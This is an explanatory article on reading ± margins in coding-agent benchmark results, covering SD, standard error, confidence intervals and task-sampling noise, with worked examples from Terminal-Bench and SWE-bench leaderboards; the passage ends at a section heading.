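# Reading ± values on coding-agent benchmarks: standard deviations, confidence intervals and overlapping results

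## What a coding-agent score is, and four numbers that can follow the ± sign

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a second program, called the harness. The harness gives the model tools and context, carries out the commands that the model issues and returns the results. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses. A benchmark for coding agents is a fixed set of programming tasks that are marked automatically, and the score measures the model and harness together. On the leaderboard for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done from a computer's command line, the Terminal-Bench team lists the model GPT-5.5 at 83.4% inside Codex CLI and at 78.2%, or 5.2 points lower, inside Terminus 2, the benchmark's own general-purpose harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats the agent being evaluated as the model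 and harness together.

Gaps between rival agents are often smaller than that. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which covers a newer version of the same benchmark, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. This version has 66 tasks, so first and third place are about two tasks apart. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the scores would change if someone measured them again. Readers hope to learn this from the margin, the number after the ± sign. But that number can be any of at least four different quantities, and for the same results the largest can be nearly six times the smallest.

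### From tasks to a pass rate

A task is one problem with a definite test of success. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real issue reported against a popular Python project. The agent gets the code and the report and has to produce a fix. Terminal-Bench tasks range more widely, from compiling software to training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed, disposable computing environment where the agent works), a set of automated tests, and a reference solution that proves the task can be done.

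The benchmark runs its tests after the agent stops. SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved only if the tests that previously failed now pass and the tests that previously passed still pass. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has copied the agent's output into a separate container for marking, which prevents many ways of passing by tampering with the tests. On both benchmarks the result is usually pass or fail, so an agent that fixes most of a bug scores the same as one that does nothing.

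One attempt by one agent at one task is a trial, and one pass through the whole benchmark, with one trial per task, is a run. The score of a run is its pass rate:

pass rate = tasks solved in the run / tasks in the benchmark

Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark and 1.5 points on a 66-task benchmark. If evaluators make several runs, they average the pass rates. They could also calculate each task's success rate and average those, which gives the same score if every task gets the same number of trials.

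This averaging is sometimes visible in the printed score. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, at 64.8%. A single run over 66 tasks can't produce that score, since solving 42 tasks gives 63.6% and solving 43 gives 65.2%. But five trials of each task make 330 trials, and 214 successes in 330 give 64.8%.

Every trial also costs money. Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text typically a few characters long, and Artificial Analysis breaks the average cost per task down into input tokens, tokens written to or read from a cache, reasoning tokens and answer tokens. Sites report costs in different units. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives a cost per test, $1.82 for GPT-5.5 and $0.88 for Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI gives a total for the whole evaluation, $4,700 for Opus 5.5. That is about $71 for each of the 66 tasks, or about $14 per attempt if the total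 covers all 330 trials. Costs vary between trials, as passes and failures do, so an average cost can be reported with any of the ± values used for a pass rate.

### Why the same agent scores differently the second time

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. At any temperature above 0, two attempts at the same task will soon differ by chance.

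Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes what remains to the system that serves the model: floating-point rounding, how the work is split across processors, and which other requests share a batch. These effects are tiny, but they can determine which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Each later token depends on the text before it, so one different token can change the rest of the attempt.

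They give an example from a task in Django, a Python web framework, that involved adding a method to a class named Paginator. Two attempts by the same agent at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. From the 94th, one proposed searching for the class and the other proposed checking the Django source code. The difference was small, but the first attempt then searched inside a single file, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

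A trial's result can vary because of the machine or the tests, as well as the model. A trial can run out of time on a slow machine, and a flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with identical code. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team raised every time limit to eight hours and repaired flaky tasks, partly to reduce this noise.

So it is better to think of each task as having a success rate than as being within an agent's ability or beyond it. Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. A run is then like tossing several hundred differently weighted coins and counting the heads. Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to the variation between runs, and tasks near 50% add the most. Lucky passes and unlucky failures largely cancel out, so a score over 500 tasks may move by only a point or two even when many individual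 tasks switch between pass and fail. This isn't specific to coding agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calls it an old lesson and cites 2018 work in deep reinforcement learning, where similar variation had made reported improvements hard to interpret.

### Four margins from the same ten runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. One was DeepSWE-preview, an open model tuned for coding, running in their own minimal harness, nano-agent. Ten runs at temperature 1.0 solved an average of 157 of the 500 tasks (31.4%). The worst run solved 144 (28.8%) and the best solved 162 (32.4%). What number should follow the ± sign to describe this spread?

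The simplest measure is the range, the highest value minus the lowest. Here that is 32.4 − 28.8 = 3.6 points. To write it after a ± sign, you halve it, which gives 1.8.

The standard deviation (SD) uses all the runs and not only the two extremes. If x is the score of a run, M the mean of the scores and n the number of runs, then

SD = √( Σ(x − M)² / (n − 1) )

where Σ means "add up over all runs". In words: take each run's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root. The result is, roughly, the typical distance of a run from the mean. For DeepSWE-preview it is 1.0 points, or five tasks.

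Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, ran their agent five times on the same benchmark and scored 79.8, 80.0, 80.6, 79.6 and 80.0. The mean is 80.0. The scores differ from it by −0.2, 0, 0.6, −0.4 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.56. Dividing by n − 1, which is 4, gives 0.14, and the square root of that is the SD, 0.37. Some authors divide by n instead and call the result the population SD, which would be 0.33 here. The difference hardly matters at ten runs, but at three the population formula makes the SD 18% smaller.

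Range and SD both describe how much single runs scatter. In *Error bars in experimental biology* (2007), Geoff Cumming, Fiona Fidler and David Vaux call such measures descriptive, as opposed to inferential measures, which concern how precisely a true mean can be estimated from the data. Here the true mean is the score DeepSWE-preview would average over an endless series of runs on these 500 tasks. Nobody can observe it, so the mean of ten runs is an estimate, and another ten runs would give a slightly different one.

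The standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate would vary:

SE = SD / √n

For the ten runs, the standard error is 1.0 / √10 = 0.32, or 0.3 after rounding. It is smaller than the SD because the mean of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

A 95% confidence interval (CI) stretches the standard error into a range of plausible values for the true mean:

95% CI = M ± t × SE

The multiplier t comes from a standard table, which lists it by "degrees of freedom", here the number of runs minus one. It is close to 1.96 with many runs and larger with few, because fewer runs give a less reliable estimate of the SD used in the formula. Ten runs give 9 degrees of freedom and a t of 2.26, so the margin is 2.26 × 0.32 = 0.7 and the interval is 30.7% to 32.1%. For the five runs of Yin and colleagues, t is 2.78 and the standard error is 0.17, so the interval is 79.5% to 80.5%.

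| How the result looks | What the margin is | Arithmetic | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4 ± 1.0 | standard deviation | from the ten scores | scatter of single runs |
| 31.4 ± 1.8 | half the range | (32.4 − 28.8) / 2 | distance between the extremes |
| 31.4 ± 0.3 | standard error | 1.0 / √10 | uncertainty about the mean |
| 31.4 ± 0.7 | 95% confidence interval | 2.26 × 0.32 | uncertainty about the mean |

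All four lines are correct and come from the same ten runs. A reader who mistakes the 0.3 for a standard deviation will expect the next run to land very close to 31.4% and be surprised by a run at 30%. A reader who mistakes the 1.8 for a confidence interval will think the mean is far less certain than it is.

Half the range can mislead when runs are lopsided, as they are here. "31.4 ± 1.8" suggests values from 29.6% to 33.2%, but the best run scored 32.4%, 1.0 points above the mean, and the worst scored 28.8%, 2.6 points below it. The worst run alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the squared distance that goes into the SD. The lopsidedness also affects the confidence interval, because the t multiplier assumes that runs follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this assumption for each of their twelve configurations, and only this one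 failed, so the 0.7 is best read as an approximation.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produces the interval. If many teams each made ten runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, but no team could tell whether its own did. The SD, not the interval, indicates where the next run is likely to fall. The chance that the interval contains the mean of another team's ten runs is below 95%, because that mean also varies; in large samples it is about 83%. *Error bars* (2013), by Martin Krzywinski and Naomi Altman, lists the belief that this chance is 95% as a common misconception.

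The mean plus or minus one standard error is also a confidence interval, though its confidence level is low. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the level is 68% in large samples and only 58% when n is 3.

### What more runs do to each number

The table below shows what to expect if the evaluators did more runs of an agent whose scores vary from run to run in a normal distribution with a true SD of 1.0 points.

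| Runs | SD | SE | 95% CI margin | Half the range, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1.0 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | about 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | about 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 25 | about 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The SD does not shrink with more runs, because repeating a measurement does not make the agent more consistent. More runs do improve the estimate of the SD, which is poor at first. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build web applications, reports SDs from three runs per model and warns that they are coarse. Under the same normal assumption, the 95% interval for a true SD estimated from three runs extends from about half the reported value to about six times it. With ten runs, the interval is between 0.7 and 1.8 times the reported value.

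The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The width of the confidence interval follows the same rule once there are about ten runs. With fewer runs, the width falls faster because t also falls, from 4.30 for three runs to 2.26 for ten. Going from three runs to ten cuts the width by more than two thirds.

The range, by contrast, can only stay the same or grow as runs are added, because a new run either lands between the existing extremes or becomes a new extreme. For the same agent, a team that makes twenty-five runs will on average report a wider half-range than a team that makes three. Half-ranges are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

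### Significance tests and p-values

Margins describe one agent at a time, but most readers want to know whether two scores differ by more than chance would explain. A significance test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the agents. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

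Suppose someone rewrites the instructions in nano-agent, makes one run before and one after, and the score rises from 31% to 33%. If the rewrite had no effect, both scores are draws from the same distribution, with an SD of about 1.0 point. The difference between two such draws has an SD of √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.4 points. Under a normal distribution, about 16% of differences would be 2 points or more in either direction, so p is about 0.16.

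If the same two averages come from ten runs each, the gap between them has a standard error of 1.0 × √(2/10) = 0.45 points. The two-point gap is about four and a half times that, so p drops below 0.001. The first calculation had to borrow its SD from the earlier ten runs because a single run before and a single run after contain no information about how much runs vary.

A p-value of 0.16 means that if the rewrite did nothing, there would be a 16% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the rewrite did nothing. A large p-value also doesn't prove that two agents are equal. Cumming and colleagues call that inference a common and serious error, since a real difference may be small, or the experiment too short to reveal it.

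All of these calculations depend on what the margin is and how many measurements it is based on. At the top of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 has 83.4% ± 2.2, and Claude Code with Claude 5 Fable has 83.1% ± 2.0. The leaderboard doesn't label these margins, though the suggested command for entering runs five trials per task. If the 2.2 is a standard deviation over five runs, the 95% confidence interval is 83.4 ± 2.7. If it is a standard error, the interval is at least ± 4.3. It may also already be a confidence interval, or half a range.

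## How to find out what an unlabelled ± value means

A caption, a footnote or another page by the same organisation often explains what a ± value means. If not, arithmetic can help, because the pass rate, the number of tasks and the number of runs limit how large each kind of margin can be. For example, ±2.2 points may be too large to be a standard error on a given benchmark but ordinary for a 95% confidence interval.

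### How evaluators label their margins

Many results are published without a margin. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For example, when the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, it announced pass rates of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5 without margins. With five trials for each of the 74 tasks, that gap is about two successes in 370 trials.

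NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors about error bars in a checklist published with each paper. According to Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, the 2021 checklist had one line on statistics, where NeurIPS asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In 2023, NeurIPS also accepted other information about statistical significance. It later began asking authors to state which sources of variability the error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether the bars extend one or two of these on either side. Recht thinks the 2021 question was reasonable but dislikes the additions. Authors may also answer "no" and give a reason, such as the amount of computing required.

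Those questions are the right ones for a reader to ask of any margin. But the checklist binds only people who submit papers to NeurIPS, and many coding-agent scores first appear on leaderboards and company websites. Ian Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at how several AI organisations label the error bars they publish there:

| Organisation | What Arawjo found | What a reader still has to work out |
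|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | a score ± a number, called only a "range" on the full leaderboard | which quantity the number is |
| Anthropic | "bootstrap sampling within problems" | standard error or confidence interval, and at what level |
| Epoch AI | standard errors, labelled in only two views of the data | what the bars are in the other views |
| Google DeepMind | accuracy ± standard error | which sources of noise it includes |
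| METR | 95% confidence intervals, labelled when the cursor is over a point | which sources of noise they include |

In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws random new samples from the recorded results, recalculates the score for each sample and measures how much the scores vary. Anthropic's phrase "within problems" suggests that every sample keeps all the problems and only their trials change. If so, the bars measure run-to-run noise but leave out the effect of which problems were chosen.

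Arawjo concludes that almost all the error bars he saw were standard errors, but he also found that most had no clear label. The missing labels weaken his conclusion, because an unlabelled standard error looks the same as an unlabelled confidence interval. He also cites Bean and colleagues' 16% figure as the share of benchmark papers that conducted statistical tests, but their category is wider and could include a paper that printed error bars without testing anything.

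Labels can also be wrong. Princeton's HAL team runs a leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Its "confidence intervals" are ranges from the lowest to the highest value across runs. With two runs of the same agent, such a range has only a 50% chance of containing the true mean, if scores are equally likely to fall above and below that mean.

*EvoWeb* gives a fuller explanation in its appendix on variability. The margins are population standard deviations over three runs, so they capture variation between runs but not the effect of which 32 applications were chosen for the benchmark. The open-source models have no margins because they ran only once. For that reason, *EvoWeb* does not rank Fable 5 (0.694) above the open-source Kimi K3 (0.684). The main results table has no margins, so a reader who looked only there would miss all of this.

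### The order of work

1. Read the caption, the footnotes, the methods section and any appendix on variability, then look for other pages on which the same organisation reports the same benchmark. If the code is public, find the line that calculates the margin. The choice of library matters: by default, the standard deviation function in NumPy divides by n, and the one in pandas divides by n − 1.
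2. Note how many tasks and runs there were, and check that the score is possible with those numbers.
3. List what the margin could be. For each candidate, calculate how large it would be on this benchmark, and cross out those that don't fit.
4. If several candidates remain, keep them all and see whether the comparison comes out differently under each. Often it doesn't.

### A single run: SWE-Bench Pro

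Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the leaderboard for a harder benchmark in the style of SWE-bench, is a simple example of the test. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at "45.89±3.60" with no label. The only hint is a footnote on how the site ranks the models, which mentions the upper and lower "CI bound" but gives no confidence level.

The score itself shows how many tasks Scale counted. The public set has 731 tasks, but no whole number out of 731 gives 45.89%, while 335 out of 730 does. So this looks like one run over 730 tasks. A single run has no standard deviation or range across runs, and its margin has to come from somewhere else. The usual source is the binomial formula, which treats the tasks as n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

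95% CI margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.4589 and n = 730, the formula for a 95% interval gives 3.61 points, very close to the printed 3.60. A standard error would be 1.84, and a 90% interval, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, would be 3.03, so only the 95% interval fits. Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the project page for the same benchmark, supports this reading because it describes its margins as 95% confidence intervals from binomial statistics on 730 problems.

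Fifteen of the 25 margins on the leaderboard match the formula to within 0.02 points, but some of the others are far off. Muse Spark 1.1, in first place, is listed at 61.50 ± 3.10, but the formula gives a margin of 3.53. Four models have a margin of 2.15, although their scores range from 9.67% to 29.94%. The formula gives 2.14 for the lowest of those scores and 3.32 for the highest, so someone may have copied the margin from one row to the others. Codestral, in last place, is listed at 1.51 ± 1.51, but the formula gives 0.88. The calculation takes a minute for a single run, so a reader comparing models near the top of the list should recalculate the margins instead of using the printed ones.

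### Five trials per task: Terminal-Bench 2.1

The ± value in GPT-5.5's score with Codex CLI, 83.4% ± 2.2, is harder to interpret because each task had several trials. Terminal-Bench (2026), the release page for version 2.1, explains why 28 of the 89 tasks changed but not how the team calculates margins. When the team first announced Terminal-Bench, it wrote only that the error bars represent "statistical certainty".

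At the suggested five trials per task, each result covers 445 trials, and the scores are consistent with this. An agent that succeeds in 371 of 445 trials scores 83.4%, but no whole number of successes gives 83.4% with one, two or three trials per task. An earlier copy of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists eleven results, including the same 83.4% ± 2.2. Ten of the eleven scores correspond to a whole number of successes out of 445, while about five would by chance.

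Now the margin. Suppose first that 2.2 is a standard error and covers run-to-run noise only. This noise is greatest if GPT-5.5 has the same success rate, 83.4%, on every task. The 445 trials are then tosses of identical coins, and the standard error is

√( 0.834 × 0.166 / 445 ) = 0.0176, or 1.8 points

Some tasks are much harder than others, which lowers the noise. An evaluator who estimates the noise on each task from its five trials, dividing by n − 1, could get a slightly higher figure, but not above 2.0, so 2.2 is too large. A standard error calculated from only five run scores could exceed the limit by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why ten of the eleven margins on Snorkel AI's copy exceed their limits.

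Testing the other candidates requires an estimate of how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation between trials that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if an agent finds all tasks equally hard, and 1 if it solves some tasks every time and the rest never. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, an analysis of public results for version 2.0, found values from 0.5 to 0.8. As the ICC rises, run-to-run noise falls in proportion to √(1 − ICC), but a standard error that also allows for the choice of tasks rises in proportion to √(1 + 4 × ICC), with five trials per task. The next table applies these factors to each reading of the 2.2.

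| What the 2.2 might be | Expected size if the ICC is 0.5 to 0.8 | ICC needed to produce 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| standard error, run-to-run noise only | 0.8 to 1.2 | none |
| standard error, task choice included | 3.1 to 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 95% CI, task choice included | 6.0 to 7.1 | none |
| 95% CI, run-to-run noise only (1.96 × SE) | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 95% CI from five run scores (2.78 × SE) | 2.2 to 3.5 | 0.80 |
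| standard deviation of five runs | 1.8 to 2.8 | 0.69 |
| half the range of five runs | 2.1 to 3.2, on average | 0.77 |

The first three readings fail. For the ± value to be a standard error that includes the choice of tasks, the tasks would have to be almost equally hard for GPT-5.5, with an ICC of 0.14. The analysis of version 2.0 found an ICC of 0.5 or more, and changing 28 tasks in version 2.1 could hardly have lowered it that far.

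A plain binomial interval over 445 trials, the kind Scale uses, also fails, because it would be 3.5 points. In addition, a more recent copy of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists two Gemini CLI entries that both score 65.8% but have margins of 2.7 and 3.3. A binomial margin depends only on the score and the number of trials, so with five trials per task it would be the same for both.

The other four readings all fit the 2.2, so choosing between them requires the other rows on the leaderboard. The recent copy of Snorkel AI's page has 18 margins, all between 1.8 and 3.3. Standard deviations from five runs would vary much more. Even if every agent had a true standard deviation of 2.6 points, about one estimate in twenty would be below 0.9 or above 4.3, and fewer than six in ten would fall between 1.8 and 3.3. The range of five runs would vary just as much, and so would an interval calculated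 from five run scores. The margins would be this steady only if the evaluators estimated the noise within each task and combined the estimates over all 89 tasks. The remaining reading is therefore the 95% interval for run-to-run noise, calculated as 1.96 standard errors.

Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 2.0 also supports this. Snorkel AI states there that each entry has a 95% confidence interval, and the margins of the top ten agents, 2.1 to 3.0 points, are about the same size as those for version 2.1. For example, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI has 82.2% ± 2.2.

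The other evidence comes from a later copy of the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, with entries dated up to 11 July 2026. All 17 of its results also appear on Snorkel AI's recent copy, with scores that match to within 0.1 points. The margins don't match:

| Agent | Score on Snorkel AI's page | Score on the later official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Claude Code | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 83.8 ± 1.2 |
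| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 83.2 ± 2.2 | 83.1 ± 1.1 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor CLI | 79.3 ± 2.9 | 79.3 ± 1.5 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74.6 ± 3.2 | 74.6 ± 1.6 |

Across all 17 agents, Snorkel AI's margins total 45.0 points and the official ones total 23.0. The ratio is 1.96, the number by which a standard error is multiplied to get the margin of a 95% confidence interval. If Snorkel AI had reported standard deviations over five runs and the Terminal-Bench team had reported standard errors, the ratio would be √5, or 2.24.

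So the 2.2 is almost certainly a 95% confidence interval for run-to-run noise, and the corresponding standard error is 1.1 points. The interval doesn't account for the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench team seems to have switched from confidence intervals to standard errors between June and July 2026, but the ± values are unlabelled in both versions of the leaderboard. Someone who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the same agents had become twice as consistent from run to run.

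### Converting one margin into another

A reader who knows the type of margin and the number of runs can convert the margin into a 95% confidence interval and compare it with margins from other sources. The multipliers below apply when the margin was calculated from whole-run scores that follow a normal distribution. The resulting intervals account only for run-to-run noise.

| Printed margin | Multiply by, for 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
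|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| population standard deviation | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| standard error | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| half the range (rough) | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.46 |

The last row relies on the average size of the range, which is about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten. Dividing a printed range by the figure for that number of runs gives a rough standard deviation. For example, the five runs of Yin and colleagues ranged from 79.6% to 80.6%, a difference of 1.0 points. Dividing by 2.3 gives 0.43, not far from the actual standard deviation of 0.37.

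At five runs, three of the four multipliers are close to 1, so if the arithmetic leaves several candidates, it matters little whether the margin is a standard deviation, half a range or already a confidence interval. If the Terminal-Bench team had published the 2.2 alone, the remaining readings would have given GPT-5.5 a 95% interval of ± 2.2, ± 2.3 or ± 2.7. A rival scoring ten points lower would be behind on any of them. Only a standard error would make the interval much wider, and the arithmetic had already excluded that.

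With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval is much wider than the standard deviation. EvoWeb reports 0.608 ± 0.023 for Opus 4.8, where 0.023 is a population standard deviation. Dividing it by 0.82 gives the sample standard deviation, 0.028, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives a 95% interval of about ± 0.07, from 0.54 to 0.68. By the same method, the cost in that row changes from $8.85 ± 1.14 per application to $8.85 ± 3.47, and Fable 5's ± 0.004 becomes ± 0.012. Fable 5's interval is still narrow, but it is based on only three runs.

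These multipliers don't work on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 margins. The evaluators seem to have combined the noise from 89 tasks, which gives a much more reliable estimate of the standard error than five run scores would, so the right multiplier is 1.96. The later leaderboard's ± 1.1 therefore becomes a 95% confidence interval of ± 2.2, not the ± 3.1 you would get by treating it as a standard error from five run scores.

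### Signs that a margin is not what it seems

If a quantity cannot be negative but its ± range extends below zero, the margin is usually a standard deviation and the data are skewed. This happens with costs, because a few long attempts can cost many times as much as the rest. If four tasks cost $1 each and a fifth costs $11, the mean is $3.00 and the standard deviation is $4.47. "$3.00 ± 4.47" describes the scatter correctly, even though its lower limit is −$1.47 and four of the five tasks cost less than the mean.

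A very small margin from three runs is also suspect as a confidence interval. Suppose a paper reports a margin of 0.3 points from three runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If that were a 95% interval, the standard deviation would be 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 points, or about 0.6 tasks, and the three scores would have to be within about one task of each other. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation on the same benchmark was five tasks. The margin is more likely to be a standard deviation or a standard error, and even then the agent would be unusually consistent.

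A ± value may also come from counting repeated trials as separate tasks. If a team runs five trials on each of 89 tasks, scores 83.4%, and enters the results into a binomial formula as 445 separate tasks, the formula gives a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. That is too wide for run-to-run noise, which is 2.2 points in the Terminal-Bench data, and much too narrow to allow for the choice of tasks, which would take 6 points or more.

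## Which sources of noise an error bar includes

The ± 2.2 on GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 83.4% includes only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Many readers instead want to know how well the agent would do on other command-line tasks of the same kind. Another 89 tasks might be easier or harder for GPT-5.5, and an interval that allows for this is about ± 6.4.

### Two margins from the same trials

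Suppose you pick a task at random and let the agent try it once. The result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent's average success rate is p, the variance of that result (the square of its standard deviation) is p(1 − p), as for a coin that lands heads with probability p. It has two parts:

p(1 − p) = B + W

B, the variance between tasks, measures how much the agent's success rate differs from task to task. W, the variance within tasks, measures how much repeated trials of the same task differ, averaged over the tasks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is B's share of the total variance, p(1 − p), so B = p(1 − p) × ICC and W = p(1 − p) × (1 − ICC).

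Now give the agent k trials on each of n tasks. Averaging the k trials divides W by k but leaves B alone, because all k trials are of the same task. Averaging over the n tasks then divides everything by n:

variance for tasks like these = (B + W/k) / n = p(1 − p)/n × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/k]

If every repetition uses the same tasks, differences between tasks can't move the score, and B drops out:

variance for these tasks = W / (nk) = p(1 − p)(1 − ICC) / (nk)

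For GPT-5.5, p is 0.834, n is 89 and k is 5, and the ICC that fits the printed margin is 0.6. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance:

- these tasks: 1.96 × √(0.834 × 0.166 × 0.4 / 445) = 0.022, or 2.2 points
- tasks like these: 1.96 × √(0.834 × 0.166 / 89 × (0.6 + 0.4/5)) = 0.064, or 6.4 points

Evaluators who have the individual results can calculate the wider margin without the ICC. They can average the five trials of each task, take the standard deviation of the 89 averages, divide it by √89 and multiply by 1.96.

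The next table shows what more trials per task would do to the two margins.

| Trials per task | 95% margin for these tasks | 95% margin for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The first margin can get as small as the evaluators' budget allows. The second never falls below 6.0 points unless someone adds tasks.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for 16 language models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Each model tried every problem five times with each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, the ICCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74 over the 14 models that had consistent settings. Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval for problems like these by only 14%, and the most variable model's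 by 23%. On average, the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems added almost nothing.

These models each wrote one program per problem, without tools and mostly at a low temperature of 0.3. Agents can be less consistent. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent ran 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Repetition helps more when the ICC is low, so the ICC is worth estimating for the agent and benchmark in question.

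### Why 445 trials are not 445 tasks

The binomial margin of ± 3.5 for 445 pooled trials overstates how much the score would vary if the same tasks were run again, because it treats lasting differences between tasks as random variation. It also understates the uncertainty about performance on similar tasks, because five trials of one task give much less information about other tasks than single trials of five tasks would.

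Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all trials can make an error bar about twice as wide as it should be or about half as wide, depending on whether the score is meant to describe only the problems tested or similar problems too. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6% on 99 problems. Pooling its 495 trials gives a margin of ± 4.3 percentage points, but the appropriate margin is about ± 2.1 for those 99 problems and about ± 9.1 for problems like them.

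They then simulated 1,000 sets of results, modelled on a system with an ICC of 0.76, and counted how often each supposed 95% interval contained the true value. The pooled interval contained the average for the larger population of problems 67% of the time. The interval for the fixed problems contained the average for those problems 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%, but contained the population average only 35% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the two formulas above imply that the ± 2.2 interval would contain the average for tasks like these about half the time.

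It is easy to treat all trials as independent by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error for confidence intervals that does this by dividing by the total number of trials, although they give the correct two-part formula a few paragraphs later, when they discuss how to split a budget between tasks and trials.

### Is a benchmark a sample of anything?

The wider margin is based on a framework for language-model evaluations from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates the average over that population, which stands for the underlying skill. Miller splits the variance into the same two parts as above, recommends calculating the standard error from each question's average score, and warns against pooling repeated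 answers. In *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, Anthropic argues that researchers should care about the population average, not the score on the particular questions.

But people wrote and selected the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks rather than drawing them at random from a list of all command-line work. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) argues formally that the spread in problem difficulty is not sampling noise, because anyone who repeats an evaluation on a published benchmark uses the same problems again. Ye would use the fixed-benchmark margin to report a score on a published benchmark or compare two models on the same problems, and the population margin when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks.

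Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, disagrees and says Terminal-Bench is incorrect to base its confidence intervals only on run-to-run noise. Wang would treat the questions as fixed only when those exact questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. In one of Wang's examples, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, and so has no run-to-run noise, B's lead means little because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 questions.

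"Incorrect" seems too strong for the ± 2.2 itself, which is a good guide to whether another laboratory with the same setup would get a similar score. Wang is right about how people use leaderboards, though. Someone choosing an agent for their own work cares about tasks that are not on the benchmark, and for that purpose ± 2.2 is much too small. Nor does the objection to random sampling justify the smaller margin. If the benchmark's authors preferred certain kinds of task, its score could be systematically too high or too low for other work, and the ± 6.4 does not allow for that either. It is best read as a minimum. Zhou and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their problems were simply the most recent ones on the site, and they report both margins. (A comparison of two agents on the same tasks cancels part of the task-sampling noise, as a later section shows.)

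### Tasks that come in groups

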